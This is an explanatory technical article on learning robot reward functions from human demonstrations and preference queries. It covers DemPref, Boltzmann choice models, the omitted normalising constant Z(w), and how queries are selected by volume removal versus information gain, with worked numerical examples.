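# Using demonstrations as a Bayesian prior for preference queries in reward learning

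## Why combine demonstrations with preference questions?

In reward learning, a robot or other AI system infers what a person wants from evidence the person supplies. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores every possible behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour the person likes more. Ordinary planning or reinforcement learning software can then search for behaviour that scores well.

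Engineers can also write the reward function themselves, but it is easy to get wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road. Another simulated robot, meant to slide a block across a table, learned to slide the table.

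Instead of relying on an engineer's guess at the reward, a system can learn it from a person's demonstrations, or by showing the person two behaviours and asking which one they prefer. Both kinds of evidence have well-known faults, but the faults differ enough that it makes sense to use both. Demonstrations give a rough first estimate of the reward, which then guides the choice of questions.

### A robot arm and its reward

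Palan and colleagues worked with a Fetch robot, which has wheels and a seven-jointed arm. The arm has to bring its gripper as close as possible to a goal on a table without hitting a box in the way, and it should stay low so that it doesn't knock things over.

One complete run of the arm, a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory, written ξ. The learner does not score a trajectory joint angle by joint angle. It measures a few features: here the gripper's average distance to the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance to the box. The list of these measurements is Φ(ξ), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

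R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ)

The reward weights w determine how much each feature counts for or against a trajectory. Someone who cares mostly about reaching the goal might have w = (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4), which penalizes distance from the goal, penalizes height half as much, and rewards distance from the box. In an invented example, trajectory A averages 2 decimetres from the goal, 3 above the table and 5 from the box, while trajectory B averages 5, 1 and 6. A scores −0.8 and B scores −2.0, so this person prefers A, even though B stays lower and further from the box.

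The engineer supplies the features, so the learner has to find only w. This is a big simplification, because if the person also cares about how jerky the motion is and no feature measures jerkiness, no choice of w will capture that preference.

The usual convention limits w to length at most 1, so that the candidate weights fill a ball of radius 1 around zero. Doubling every weight doubles every score and never changes which of two trajectories comes out ahead, so nothing is lost by the limit as far as the ranking goes. (Length does matter for how reliable the person's answers look, as the choice model below makes clear.)

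### What a demonstration offers, and what a question offers

To demonstrate, the person steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard, or moves its arm by hand. A single trajectory shows where the arm should go, how low it should stay and how wide a detour it should make around the box. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) describe what the learner gets from it as "informative but imprecise".

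Much of the imprecision in demonstrations comes from the controls. A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes an experienced robot user who tried the reaching task with a joystick. The motion was choppy, and the arm never quite reached the goal. A joystick has far fewer degrees of freedom than the arm, and more elaborate controllers are hard to use for other reasons.

Practice with the joystick wouldn't make demonstrations fully reliable, because people do not always want a robot to do what they would do themselves. Palan and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues (2017), who found that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do. People may also overlook things that matter while they are demonstrating. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of someone who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee, keeps the mug well clear of the laptop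 and pays little attention to how close it passes to a person. That demonstration is good evidence of how far the mug should stay from the laptop, but poor evidence of how far it should stay from the person.

The reaching task also shows a risk of relying on demonstrations alone. In the user study by Palan and colleagues, a robot that learned only from five demonstrations in many cases did not even try to reach the goal, because it had learned to put too much weight on staying away from the box. The blog post attributes this to poor demonstrations. The paper instead attributes it to overfitting to the training layout, since the box was closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. If the paper is right, poor demonstrations were only part of the cause, and more varied training layouts would also have helped.

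Answering a preference query is much easier than giving a demonstration. The person watches a few trajectories, usually two, and picks one, without having to produce a good motion. The answer is about the robot's behavior, which is more relevant to the reward being learned than the person's manual skill is.

Answering preference queries takes less physical effort than giving demonstrations, but there is little evidence so far that it takes much less mental effort. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from 12 people who answered preference queries and 12 others who gave corrective demonstrations by moving the arm. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant and that nearly disappeared when they excluded physical demand.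 In the Palan study, users did not find a system with 15 questions significantly easier to use than demonstrations alone. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for the computer to work out each question, which is a problem with the software rather than with asking questions.

The main drawback of a preference question is that it yields so little information. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, likewise criticize preference comparisons because the answer is binary and the person cannot explain it. Calculating how much information a binary answer can provide requires a model of how people choose and a measure of uncertainty.

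### From an answer to a belief

People don't always pick the trajectory with the higher reward, particularly when the two are close. The Boltzmann choice model captures this. It gives the probability that a person with weights w picks A over B:

P(A | w) = exp(β w·Φ(A)) / [exp(β w·Φ(A)) + exp(β w·Φ(B))]

The probability that the person picks A depends only on the difference in reward and on β, the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person's choices follow their reward. In the example above, the difference is 1.2 in favour of A, so the person picks A about 77% of the time with β = 1, about 97% with β = 3, and 50% with β = 0. Since β multiplies w, halving all the weights has the same effect as halving β, so a shorter w inside the ball describes a person whose answers are noisier.

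The learner does not know w, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over all the candidate weights. Each answer changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new p(w) ∝ old p(w) × P(answer | w)

The learner multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the person's answer, then rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose there are two candidates, equally likely at first. One is the goal-minded weights from before, and the other is w = (−0.2, −0.9, 0.2), for a person who mainly wants the arm kept low. With β = 1, the second candidate gives A only a 20% chance. If the person picks A, the probability of the goal-minded candidate rises from 50% to about 80%.

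Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a list of probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit. The answer above left an 80–20 split, which has an entropy of about 0.73 bits, so it reduced the entropy by about 0.27 bits. If the person had picked B, the reduction would have been a little smaller. The question's information gain is the average reduction over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is, which here is a quarter of a bit.

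The answer to a comparison can give the learner at most 1 bit of information about the reward weights w, because it has only two possible values. A question provides the full bit only if the learner thinks both answers are equally likely and the person would answer without noise, whatever their weights. Real questions provide less, sometimes much less.

### Starting with no idea

The standard way to learn from questions alone goes back to *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). That work was on driving, where a question shows two ways a car might behave in the same traffic situation. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail and assumes that no demonstrations are available. The belief therefore starts uniform over the unit ball, with every candidate w equally likely. Later work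 uses this approach, uninformed preference learning, as the baseline for measuring what a demonstration adds.

In each round, the learner draws samples from its current belief and uses them to construct two trajectories, so that the person's choice between them is as uncertain as possible under that belief. The person picks one. The learner then updates its belief using Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model (in effect with β = 1), and starts the next round from the updated belief.

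A question corresponds to a flat cut through the centre of the ball, separating the weights that favour A from those that favour B. The answer lowers the probability of the weights on the rejected side.

Sadigh measures progress with the alignment score, the average cosine similarity between weights drawn from the belief and the true weights. The score starts at 0 because for every weight vector w in the ball, the opposite vector −w is equally likely. It would reach 1 if the belief put all its probability on the right direction. In a simulation with five features, including lane keeping, speed and collision avoidance, the belief was close to the true weights after 200 answers from a simulated driver.

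Palan and colleagues observe that preference-based methods usually take a long time to find the rough region where the true weights lie, then become quick and accurate. The start is slow because a uniform belief leaves even the signs of the weights open. In the reaching task, it includes the possibility that the person wants the gripper far from the goal, high in the air and right up against the box. The weights with all three signs correct fill one eighth of the ball. Narrowing the ball to that eighth takes 3 bits, which requires at least three perfectly reliable answers, or about twelve answers at a quarter of a bit each. With ten features, the share is one in 1,024, and the learner needs 10 bits just to learn which features are good and which are bad.

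An early preference question can give the robot as many bits of information as any later one. But the person has to answer these questions one at a time, to tell the robot things that anyone could see from a single half-decent demonstration of the task.

Sadigh's study with people started from a reference distribution over the reward weights instead of a uniform one, then used ten questions to adapt the weights to each participant. The dissertation doesn't discuss this choice at length, but the choice suggests that a uniform starting belief was already awkward to use when real people had to answer.

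### Demonstrations find the region, questions refine it

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to give preference learning a head start. The person teaching the learner first gives one or more demonstrations. The learner uses them to update its uniform belief about the reward by Bayes' rule, with a Boltzmann model of how people demonstrate. Preference learning then proceeds much as in Sadigh and colleagues' method, but starts from this demonstration-based prior.

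The reasoning is that demonstrations give the learner more information, while answers to preference questions are more accurate. At the start, when the learner does not know whether the arm should approach the goal or avoid it, an inaccurate source is good enough. Later, when the learner needs to know how much extra height to accept for more distance from the box, a shaky joystick demonstration provides little information, but a comparison between two well-chosen trajectories can test that tradeoff directly. Bıyık and colleagues add that demonstrations are passive evidence, so the robot cannot use them to probe what it is unsure about.

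Palan and colleagues credit Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with combining demonstrations and preference questions earlier, for Atari games and without a model of how the system behaves. Palan and colleagues focused on physical robots, where human data is slow and expensive to collect. They therefore kept the reward simple and chose the questions actively, and people could train a robot arm in about 30 minutes.

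By 2026, starting from demonstrations had become common. Merker and colleagues' baseline, which they label "Standard", forms an initial belief from demonstrations and then selects questions by information gain. *CRED* (2026), which designs both the environments and the trajectories for its questions, still uses a uniform prior in all its experiments for generality, but notes that domain knowledge could supply a better one.

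The Boltzmann model never gives any behaviour a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule never eliminates a candidate reward function. Palan and colleagues write of a "small region" that contains the true reward and of searching a smaller space, which is a helpful picture but easy to take too literally. The blog post is closer to the mathematics when it describes upweighting likely reward functions and downweighting unlikely ones. In the earlier example, if the person picked A in five comparisons like that one, the candidate that rewards keeping the arm low would fall to about one chance in 900, but a run of contrary answers could make it likely again. Eliminating it would require an infinite β, which amounts to treating the person as infallible.

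The difference between a prior and a hard cut matters most when a demonstration is bad. If the prior makes the true weights improbable, the learner can still recover them by asking extra questions, which would be impossible if a hard cut had removed them. In practice the distinction is slightly less sharp, because the computer represents the belief by a finite set of samples. If the true weights lie in a region of very low probability, there may be no sample near them, and the learner will then ignore them when choosing the next question, as if they had been cut. The update still leaves them with some probability, though, and since the learner draws new samples after every answer, samples can appear near them again once the answers begin to favour them.

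## How does a demonstration become a distribution over reward weights?

The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from a demonstration, just as it does from an answer to a preference query. For each candidate w, it needs the probability that a person with those weights would have produced the trajectory it saw. The corresponding probability for a preference query is easy to compute, because the person chose between two trajectories and the learner knows both. A demonstrator in effect chooses from every trajectory the robot could have carried out, so the probability of the chosen one depends on how good all the others are under w, which causes most of the difficulty in building a prior from demonstrations.

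### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. Early methods returned a single reward function, but Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour is rarely enough to identify just one. In their example, an expert repeatedly takes an action that leads at random to one of three states, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which state the expert wants. They therefore computed a probability distribution over reward functions.

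Their learner observes a list of states and the action the expert took in each. It scores an action by Q*(s, a, R), the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if the reward function is R (later rewards count for somewhat less). The likelihood of one observation is

P(s, a | R) = exp(α Q*(s, a, R)) / Z

so the expert probably takes actions that look good under R, but may also make mistakes. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, and does the same job as the rationality coefficient β. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert's choice in a state doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. Given R, the observations are then independent, and the learner can multiply their likelihoods together.

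They also proved that a planner minimizes its expected loss by taking the mean of the final belief and planning as if that were the true reward function. With a linear reward, this means planning with the mean of w.

DemPref applies the same idea to whole trajectories. The reward of a trajectory is simply w·Φ(ξ), so there is no Q* to work out:

P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)), summed over all available trajectories ξ′

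Z(w) is the normalising constant. It is constant in the sense that every trajectory has the same one, but it changes with w.

If the person gives L demonstrations, the learner multiplies their likelihoods, which adds up their features in the exponent:

p(w | demonstrations) ∝ p(w) × exp(β w·ΣΦ) / Z(w)^L

Here ΣΦ is the sum of the demonstrations' feature vectors. Bıyık and colleagues state that the multiplication assumes people don't think about their earlier demonstrations when they give a new one. That is doubtful if someone is trying to make up for a clumsy first attempt. In Hoegerman and Losey's *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), 10 people pushed a robot arm to correct its motion several times in a row. The learner estimated the reward more accurately when its model let each correction build on the one before. Separate demonstrations probably depend on each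 other less than successive corrections do, so the assumption should do less harm with demonstrations.

The β for demonstrations can differ from the β for answers. At β = 0 the learner ignores the demonstrations, and at a very high β it treats every wobble of the joystick as intended, so the choice of β matters a lot when the demonstrations are poor.

### An example with two features

Suppose that trajectories have two features, speed and clearance (the distance kept from an obstacle), and that the robot has only four trajectories available:

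- P = (1, 1), fast with a wide berth
- Q = (1, 0), fast and close
- R = (0, 1), slow with a wide berth
- S = (0, 0), slow and close

The learner starts with four equally likely candidate weights: (1, 0) for a person who wants speed, (0, 1) for one who wants clearance, (−1, 0) for one who wants the robot slow, and (0, −1) for one who wants it to pass close. The person demonstrates Q, and β is 2.

Under (1, 0), P and Q score 1 while R and S score 0, so Z = 2e² + 2 = 16.78 and the probability of demonstrating Q is 7.39/16.78, or 0.440. Under (0, −1), Q and S score 0 while P and R score −1, so Z = 2 + 2e⁻² = 2.27 and the probability of Q is 1/2.27, also 0.440. The other two candidates each give Q a probability of 0.060. The four probabilities happen to add up to 1, so they are also the posterior, the belief after the demonstration.

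The learner's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.53. Most of the probability is now split evenly between two hypotheses, that the person likes speed and that the person dislikes clearance. This is reasonable because the person could have chosen S, which passes just as close but is slower, or P, which is just as fast but keeps more clearance. Passing up S is evidence for wanting speed, and passing up P is equally strong evidence against wanting clearance.

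### The constant that DemPref leaves out

The prior that Palan and colleagues give for DemPref is

p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β w·ΣΦ)

for w in the unit ball. The uniform starting belief drops out because it has the same value everywhere in the ball. But Z(w) has dropped out too, and it doesn't have the same value everywhere. Bıyık and colleagues' later version has the same gap.

The omission of the factor 1/Z(w) is easy to miss in the derivation. Both papers model the demonstrator as P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(ξ)), which is correct when w is fixed and ξ varies. In Bayes' rule ξ is fixed and w varies, so 1/Z(w) is no longer a constant. The problem predates DemPref. Ramachandran and Amir include a constant in each likelihood, but then merge it into the posterior's overall constant and sample from the exponential alone. Their scatter plots for a 16-state problem still show a belief close to the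 true distribution of rewards, so the shortcut does not always cause visible errors.

In the two-feature example it does:

| Weights | The person wants | Z(w) | Exact posterior | Shortcut without Z(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | speed | 16.78 | 0.440 | 0.776 |
| (0, 1) | clearance | 16.78 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| (−1, 0) | slowness | 2.27 | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| (0, −1) | closeness | 2.27 | 0.440 | 0.105 |

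The shortcut doesn't account for the clearance the demonstrator passed up. Q has a clearance of 0, so the clearance weight is multiplied by 0, and a demonstrator who loves clearance comes out as likely as one who hates it. The shortcut also leaves too little uncertainty, 1.05 bits instead of 1.53.

More demonstrations make the shortcut's error worse, because the missing factor is Z(w)^L. If the person demonstrates Q a second time, the exact posterior still gives speed and closeness a probability of 0.491 each, while the shortcut gives speed 0.96.

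With other features the shortcut can get the direction of a preference backwards. Suppose that the goal-minded person from the reaching example, with w = (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4), demonstrates trajectory A. With the raw distances as features, A scores −0.8 under the true weights and +0.8 under their exact opposite. At β = 1, the shortcut therefore makes someone who wants the gripper far from the goal about five times as likely as the person who actually gave the demonstration. (A working implementation has to avoid this somehow, for instance by measuring the features from a different zero point.)

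Hoegerman and Losey use an even smaller example, where a robot must learn whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. In their reward function, a person who wants it horizontal gives every angle a low score, even the best one, while a person who wants it vertical gives every angle a higher score. Suppose the demonstrator holds the cup perfectly horizontal. At β = 1, the exact calculation gives a 95% probability that they want it horizontal, and the shortcut gives 3%. As β increases, the shortcut converges on vertical regardless of what the person demonstrates. Losey also co-wrote the later DemPref paper, which the 2023 paper lists among the methods that ignore the constant.

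### Why subtracting the average helps

In the two-feature example, subtracting the average trajectory's features, (0.5, 0.5), from those of all four trajectories fixes the shortcut. Q becomes (0.5, −0.5), so the shortcut now computes exp(1) for speed and for closeness, and exp(−1) for clearance and for slowness. Rescaled to sum to 1, these values are 0.440, 0.440, 0.060 and 0.060, which is the exact posterior.

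Centring the features does not change the exact answer. Subtracting a vector c from every feature vector multiplies both the demonstration's exponentiated score and Z(w) by exp(−β w·c), so the factor cancels. The shortcut omits Z(w), so the factor remains and the answer depends on where the designer put the zero of each feature. In the centred example, every candidate gives two trajectories a score of 0.5 and the other two a score of −0.5. Z is therefore 6.17 for all four candidates, and omitting it does not change the answer.

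For a more general view, one can expand the logarithm of Z(w). With N trajectories whose average feature vector is m,

ln Z(w) = ln N + β w·m + (β²/2) × variance of w·Φ + further terms

where the variance is taken across the available trajectories. By leaving out Z(w), the shortcut gives the demonstrator credit for features that the average trajectory has anyway. Centring makes m zero and removes that error. It does nothing about the variance or the terms after it.

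The variance makes the shortcut inaccurate whenever the features have different spreads. Suppose someone measures clearance in a unit half as large, so that after centring it runs from −1 to 1 while speed still runs from −0.5 to 0.5. For a demonstration of Q, the exact posterior is then 0.440 for speed and 0.491 for closeness, but the shortcut gives 0.256 and 0.696. The learner then assigns too much probability to the person wanting to pass close to obstacles, largely because of the choice of units. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this error, but it doesn't correct for correlations between features. If three standardized features rise and fall together, the variance of w·Φ is up to three times as large for weights that reward all three as for weights that reward only one, so the shortcut favours weights that reward all three.

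Even with equal spreads and zero correlation, the shortcut is accurate only if β is small. The centred example was exactly right partly because it had only four candidates. A fifth candidate that weights speed and clearance equally, (0.71, 0.71), has a Z 3% larger than the others' at β = 2, which hardly matters. At β = 10 its Z is four times as large, so with three demonstrations the shortcut overrates it by a factor of about 60.

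Hoegerman and Losey worked out when the constant doesn't depend on the reward weights. For weights of length 1, they require the feature vectors of the available trajectories to form a sphere centred on zero. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since a filled ball would also work if the trajectories were spread evenly in every direction. Either way, the condition is demanding, and they point out that ordinary robot features don't meet it. For example, a trajectory that stays low and keeps the cup level may have features near zero, while one that goes high and tilts the cup has large ones.

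DemPref's unit ball also contains weights shorter than 1, which adds a problem that rescaling the features cannot fix. Z(w) grows with the length of w even when the features form a perfect sphere. In the centred example, after a demonstration of Q, the full-length weights (1, 0) are 1.76 times as likely as weights of zero under the exact calculation, but 2.72 times as likely under the shortcut. Since length represents reliability, the shortcut tends to overestimate how reliable the demonstrator is.

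In APReL, a Python library for active preference-based learning, the prior is the product of the starting belief and the probabilities of the demonstrations (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021). The formula for those probabilities comes from a "user model" that the designer selects. The paper does not specify whether this model divides by Z(w), so anyone who gives the library demonstrations should check the code of the model they use.

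APReL's documentation does centre its features. Its *Example* is about a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and the features are the car's lowest position, highest position and average speed. The code subtracts each feature's average over random trajectories and divides by its standard deviation. The documentation says this step isn't necessary but may sometimes make learning faster. That is reasonable advice for this example, which uses only preference queries. A comparison depends on the difference between two trajectories, so subtracting the same vector from both changes nothing. With demonstrations and no Z(w), the subtraction could determine whether the prior points in the right direction. Leaving out Z(w) still wouldn't be exact here, because the three features are correlated, as the documentation notes. The car has to go further back, and faster, to get further up.

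### Drawing samples from the belief

The learner can list the probability of every candidate when there are only four, but when the candidates fill a ball it needs samples, usually drawn with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts at some w in the ball and proposes a small random step to w′. It then divides the posterior probability of w′ by that of w. If the ratio is 1 or more, it moves to w′. If the ratio is less than 1, say 0.3, it moves with that probability and otherwise stays and counts w again. After many steps, the points it has visited are distributed roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Each answer to a preference query adds one factor to the posterior, and the same procedure can then sample from the updated posterior.

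The algorithm is popular because it never needs the total probability that makes the posterior add up to 1. The University of Helsinki's *Bayesian inference with MCMC* explains that the algorithm can use an unnormalised density because this total is the same for every w and cancels in the ratio. The normalising constant Z(w) doesn't cancel, because the ratio contains Z(w) for the current weights and Z(w′) for the proposed ones, and these can differ. Suppose the sampler in the uncentred example is at (0, −1) and proposes (1, 0). The true ratio is 1, so the sampler should always accept this move and its reverse. Leaving out Z(w) and Z(w′) changes the ratio to 7.39, so the sampler still always accepts the move but accepts its reverse only 14% of the time.

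Leaving out Z(w) does mean that each sampling step takes very little computation. DemPref's formula needs no policy, so the sampler adds up the demonstrations' features once, and each step then takes one multiplication per feature and an exponential. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, needs the best policy for every reward function it visits. It saves work by keeping the current policy and updating it only when the reward has changed enough to make another policy better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the steps much simpler and so scales better than PolicyWalk. It also extends this kind of sampling to continuous spaces and uses gradients to guide the steps.

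### What it costs to put the constant back

Computing the exact sum is infeasible for a real robot. If each of the Fetch arm's seven joints could make only three different movements in each of ten time steps, there would already be 3⁷⁰ trajectories, about 2.5 × 10³³. Real movements are continuous, so the sum becomes an integral over 70 dimensions, which the sampler must evaluate at every w′ it proposes.

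A sample of trajectories gives a rough estimate of the sum. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol et al., 2022) uses such an estimate in a system that can also choose which type of feedback to request. The system generates N trajectories by taking random actions from the robot's starting state, and treats the demonstration as a choice from that list. It has to simulate the trajectories only once, because their features don't depend on w. With 10,000 trajectories and three features, estimating Z(w) for one value of w takes about 30,000 multiplications and 10,000 exponentials, which a computer does in a fraction of a millisecond.

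INQUIRE does not use Metropolis-Hastings. It starts from a set of random weight vectors and moves each one uphill, towards weights that make all the feedback so far more likely. For a demonstration ξ, the direction of the move is

β × [Φ(ξ) − the average features of the trajectories that a person with weights w would choose]

The shortcut leaves out Z(w), which removes the second term from this formula, so the demonstration pulls w towards its own features even when w already predicts them. At w = 0, under the model, the person chooses at random, so the second term is the plain average of the features, the same average that centring subtracts. As w moves away from zero, the expected features change, but centring still subtracts the same amount.

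INQUIRE relies on an estimate of its uncertainty, but its uphill moves produce weights that are not draws from the posterior. The likelihood for demonstrations and preference answers has no separate peaks, so the weights would tend to gather in one place if the moves went on long enough. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends partly on when the moves stop.

Random trajectories also make a poor comparison for a skilled demonstrator. Random joint movements almost never bring a gripper to a goal, so a decent demonstration may score higher than every sampled trajectory under a wide range of weights. Those weights all give the demonstration a probability near 1, and the learner can't tell them apart. Hoegerman and Losey reach a similar conclusion mathematically. At high β, the few best trajectories dominate Z(w), and a finite random sample is likely to miss them. Fitzgerald and colleagues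 set β to 20 for every type of feedback after trying different values, although whether that is high depends on the scale of the features.

At high β, replacing Z(w) with the exponentiated score of the single best trajectory works better, and the error goes to zero as β grows. In the two-feature example, this happens to give the exact posterior even at β = 2. But the robot now has to solve a planning problem at every step of the sampler to find the best trajectory for each w′.

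Hoegerman and Losey's own proposal avoids calculating the constant, by borrowing a technique from statistics called Double Metropolis-Hastings. Whenever the sampler proposes w′, a second, inner sampler generates a trajectory ξ′ of the kind that a person with weights w′ would demonstrate. The acceptance rule includes the probability of ξ′ under both sets of weights, arranged so that Z(w) and Z(w′) each appear once above and once below the line and cancel. For a single demonstration, a uniform starting belief and a linear reward, the ratio simplifies to

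exp(β (w′ − w)·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)))

The shortcut uses the same ratio without Φ(ξ′). Like centring, Double Metropolis-Hastings subtracts from the demonstration's features, but it subtracts the features of a trajectory that suits the proposed weights rather than a fixed average. On the cup problem, Double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of steps. A trajectory in that problem is a single angle, and the inner sampler would need more computation for a seven-jointed arm.

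They compared the methods on three simulated tasks (pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee), each with two features. For each task, 100 simulated people with random weights each gave three demonstrations, once with a fairly noisy β of 5 and once with a β of 25, at which they nearly always chose the best trajectory. In every task, ignoring the constant gave the largest error and Double Metropolis-Hastings the smallest. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model exactly, which favours methods that calculate that model correctly. Double Metropolis-Hastings also did best in the study with 10 real people, where methods didn't have this advantage, though those people gave corrections rather than full demonstrations.

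Even when Z(w) is computed correctly, the posterior depends on which trajectories it sums over. The Boltzmann model treats each trajectory as a separate option, even if it is nearly identical to another. Suppose the two-feature robot has four almost indistinguishable versions of P, the fast trajectory with a wide berth. A person would hardly notice, but under the model, a demonstration of Q now counts as rejecting four separate trajectories with good clearance. The exact posterior for closeness rises from 0.440 to 0.584, and for speed it falls to 0.297. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model that accounts for the distances between trajectories, so that similar ones influence the choice together. It explained people's choices better than the Boltzmann model in a user study, and it gave more accurate inference in toy environments with a known true reward.

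## How does the prior change which questions are asked?

After the demonstrations, DemPref runs the same loop as uninformed preference learning. It samples weights from the belief, uses them to score candidate queries, asks the highest-scoring one and updates the belief with the answer. In the first round, the belief is the demonstration-based prior. The prior still affects later rounds because each update multiplies the current belief by the likelihood of the answer.

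The learner plans only one question ahead. Bıyık and colleagues note that planning a whole series of questions, with a different follow-up for each possible answer, is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

The belief determines the scores in every version of this loop. *CRED* also uses the belief to generate the trajectories in the queries, and a variant of DemPref called iterated correction keeps the demonstration as one of the options.

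### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues introduced the scoring rule that DemPref first used, volume removal. Suppose a query has K possible answers, and let p(q) be the probability of answer q averaged over the belief. This is the learner's own prediction of how often it will hear q. When the answer arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief by P(q | w). Before the learner rescales the belief, its total falls from 1 to p(q), so the answer has removed a volume of 1 − p(q). Averaged over the possible answers, the expected volume removed is

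Σ p(q) × (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²

With two possible answers, the expected removed volume is largest, at 0.5, when the learner assigns each answer probability ½. Palan and colleagues instead maximise the smaller of the two removed volumes, which is also largest at ½. Under both criteria, the learner chooses the question whose answer it is least able to predict.

The trouble is that an answer can be hard to predict because the person has no reason to prefer either option. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a query with K identical trajectories gets the best possible score. The proof is short. The p(q) add up to 1, so

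Σ p(q)² − 1/K = Σ (p(q) − 1/K)² ≥ 0

and no query can score more than 1 − 1/K. If all the options are identical, the choice model gives each a probability of 1/K whatever w is. Every p(q) is then 1/K, and the query scores exactly 1 − 1/K. The learner would be asking the person to choose between a trajectory and itself.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in practice. The 2019 paper explains that the optimisation has many local optima, so the software usually stops at some other query before it finds the useless one. But these other queries can still be very hard to answer. In the paper's example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal splits the range in the middle, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

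With a uniform belief over the unit ball, volume removal gives every two-option query a perfect score. Each w is as likely as −w, and the two make opposite predictions. If w gives trajectory A an 80% chance of being chosen, −w gives it 20%. The average predicted probability is therefore exactly ½ for either trajectory in any pair. In uninformed preference learning, only random variation in the samples can then lead volume removal to prefer one first question over another. After a demonstration, w and −w are no longer equally likely, so the scores differ from the first question on.

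This assumes that the probabilities of the answers add up to 1, as they do in the Boltzmann model. Palan and colleagues, following Sadigh and colleagues, also give a simplified formula in which the probability of choosing A over B is min(1, exp(w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)))). If the trajectories are identical, both answers have probability 1, so neither removes any volume and the query gets the worst possible score. Whether volume removal favours identical options therefore depends on which formula the software uses.

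### Information gain

In symbols, a query's information gain is

I = H(w) − Σ p(q) H(w | q)

Here H(w) is the entropy before the question and H(w | q) the entropy after answer q. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of w divided by the old one is P(q | w)/p(q), so the information gain is also the average of log₂ [P(q | w)/p(q)] over the weights and the answers. Splitting that logarithm in two gives

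I = H(q) − average over w of H(q | w)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew w, because the person is undecided. Volume removal depends only on the first. Information gain subtracts the second, so it favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently.

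If the options are identical, P(q | w) and p(q) are both 1/K, so the logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the information gain is 0. Information gain can never be negative, because the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. Identical options therefore now get the worst possible score.

With M sample weights, the learner computes

I ≈ (1/M) Σ P(q | w) log₂ [P(q | w)/p(q)]

summed over the samples and the answers, with p(q) averaged over the same samples. This takes about as much computation as volume removal. It also requires no extra term for how easy a question is, since the choice model already contains the person's indecision. (If the model gets that indecision wrong, for instance with too high a β, the learner will overestimate how easily people can tell similar trajectories apart.)

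*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) observes that volume removal and information gain both aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters, which isn't quite the same as learning how the robot should behave. For example, learning the length of w reduces this uncertainty but never changes which trajectory is best.

### Which question to ask after the demonstration

In the two-feature example, the robot has four trajectories: P is fast with a wide berth, Q is fast and close, R is slow with a wide berth, and S is slow and close. The person demonstrated Q, after which the learner assigns a probability of 0.44 to their wanting speed and 0.44 to their wanting closeness. With β = 2 for the answers, the possible queries score as follows. "Exact" is the belief calculated with the normalising constant Z(w), and "shortcut" is the belief calculated without it.

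| Query | Information gain before the demonstration | After, exact | After, shortcut | Volume removal before the demonstration | After, exact | After, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or S | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.332 |
| Q or R | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.5 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| P or Q, R or S | 0.236 | 0.175 | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| P or R, Q or S | 0.236 | 0.175 | 0.115 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.332 |
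| P or P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the demonstration, the questions "P or S" and "Q or R" are equally useful to the learner. Each separates two of the four candidates from the other two and provides 0.473 bits of information.

After the demonstration, "Q or R" is less than half as informative as it was before. Someone who wants speed and someone who wants to pass close would both pick Q, so the learner can predict the answer with 79% confidence. "P or S" is as informative as before because, of these two likely candidates, the first would pick P and the second would pick S. The main remaining ambiguity is which of the two the person is, so a learner that maximizes information gain asks "P or S".

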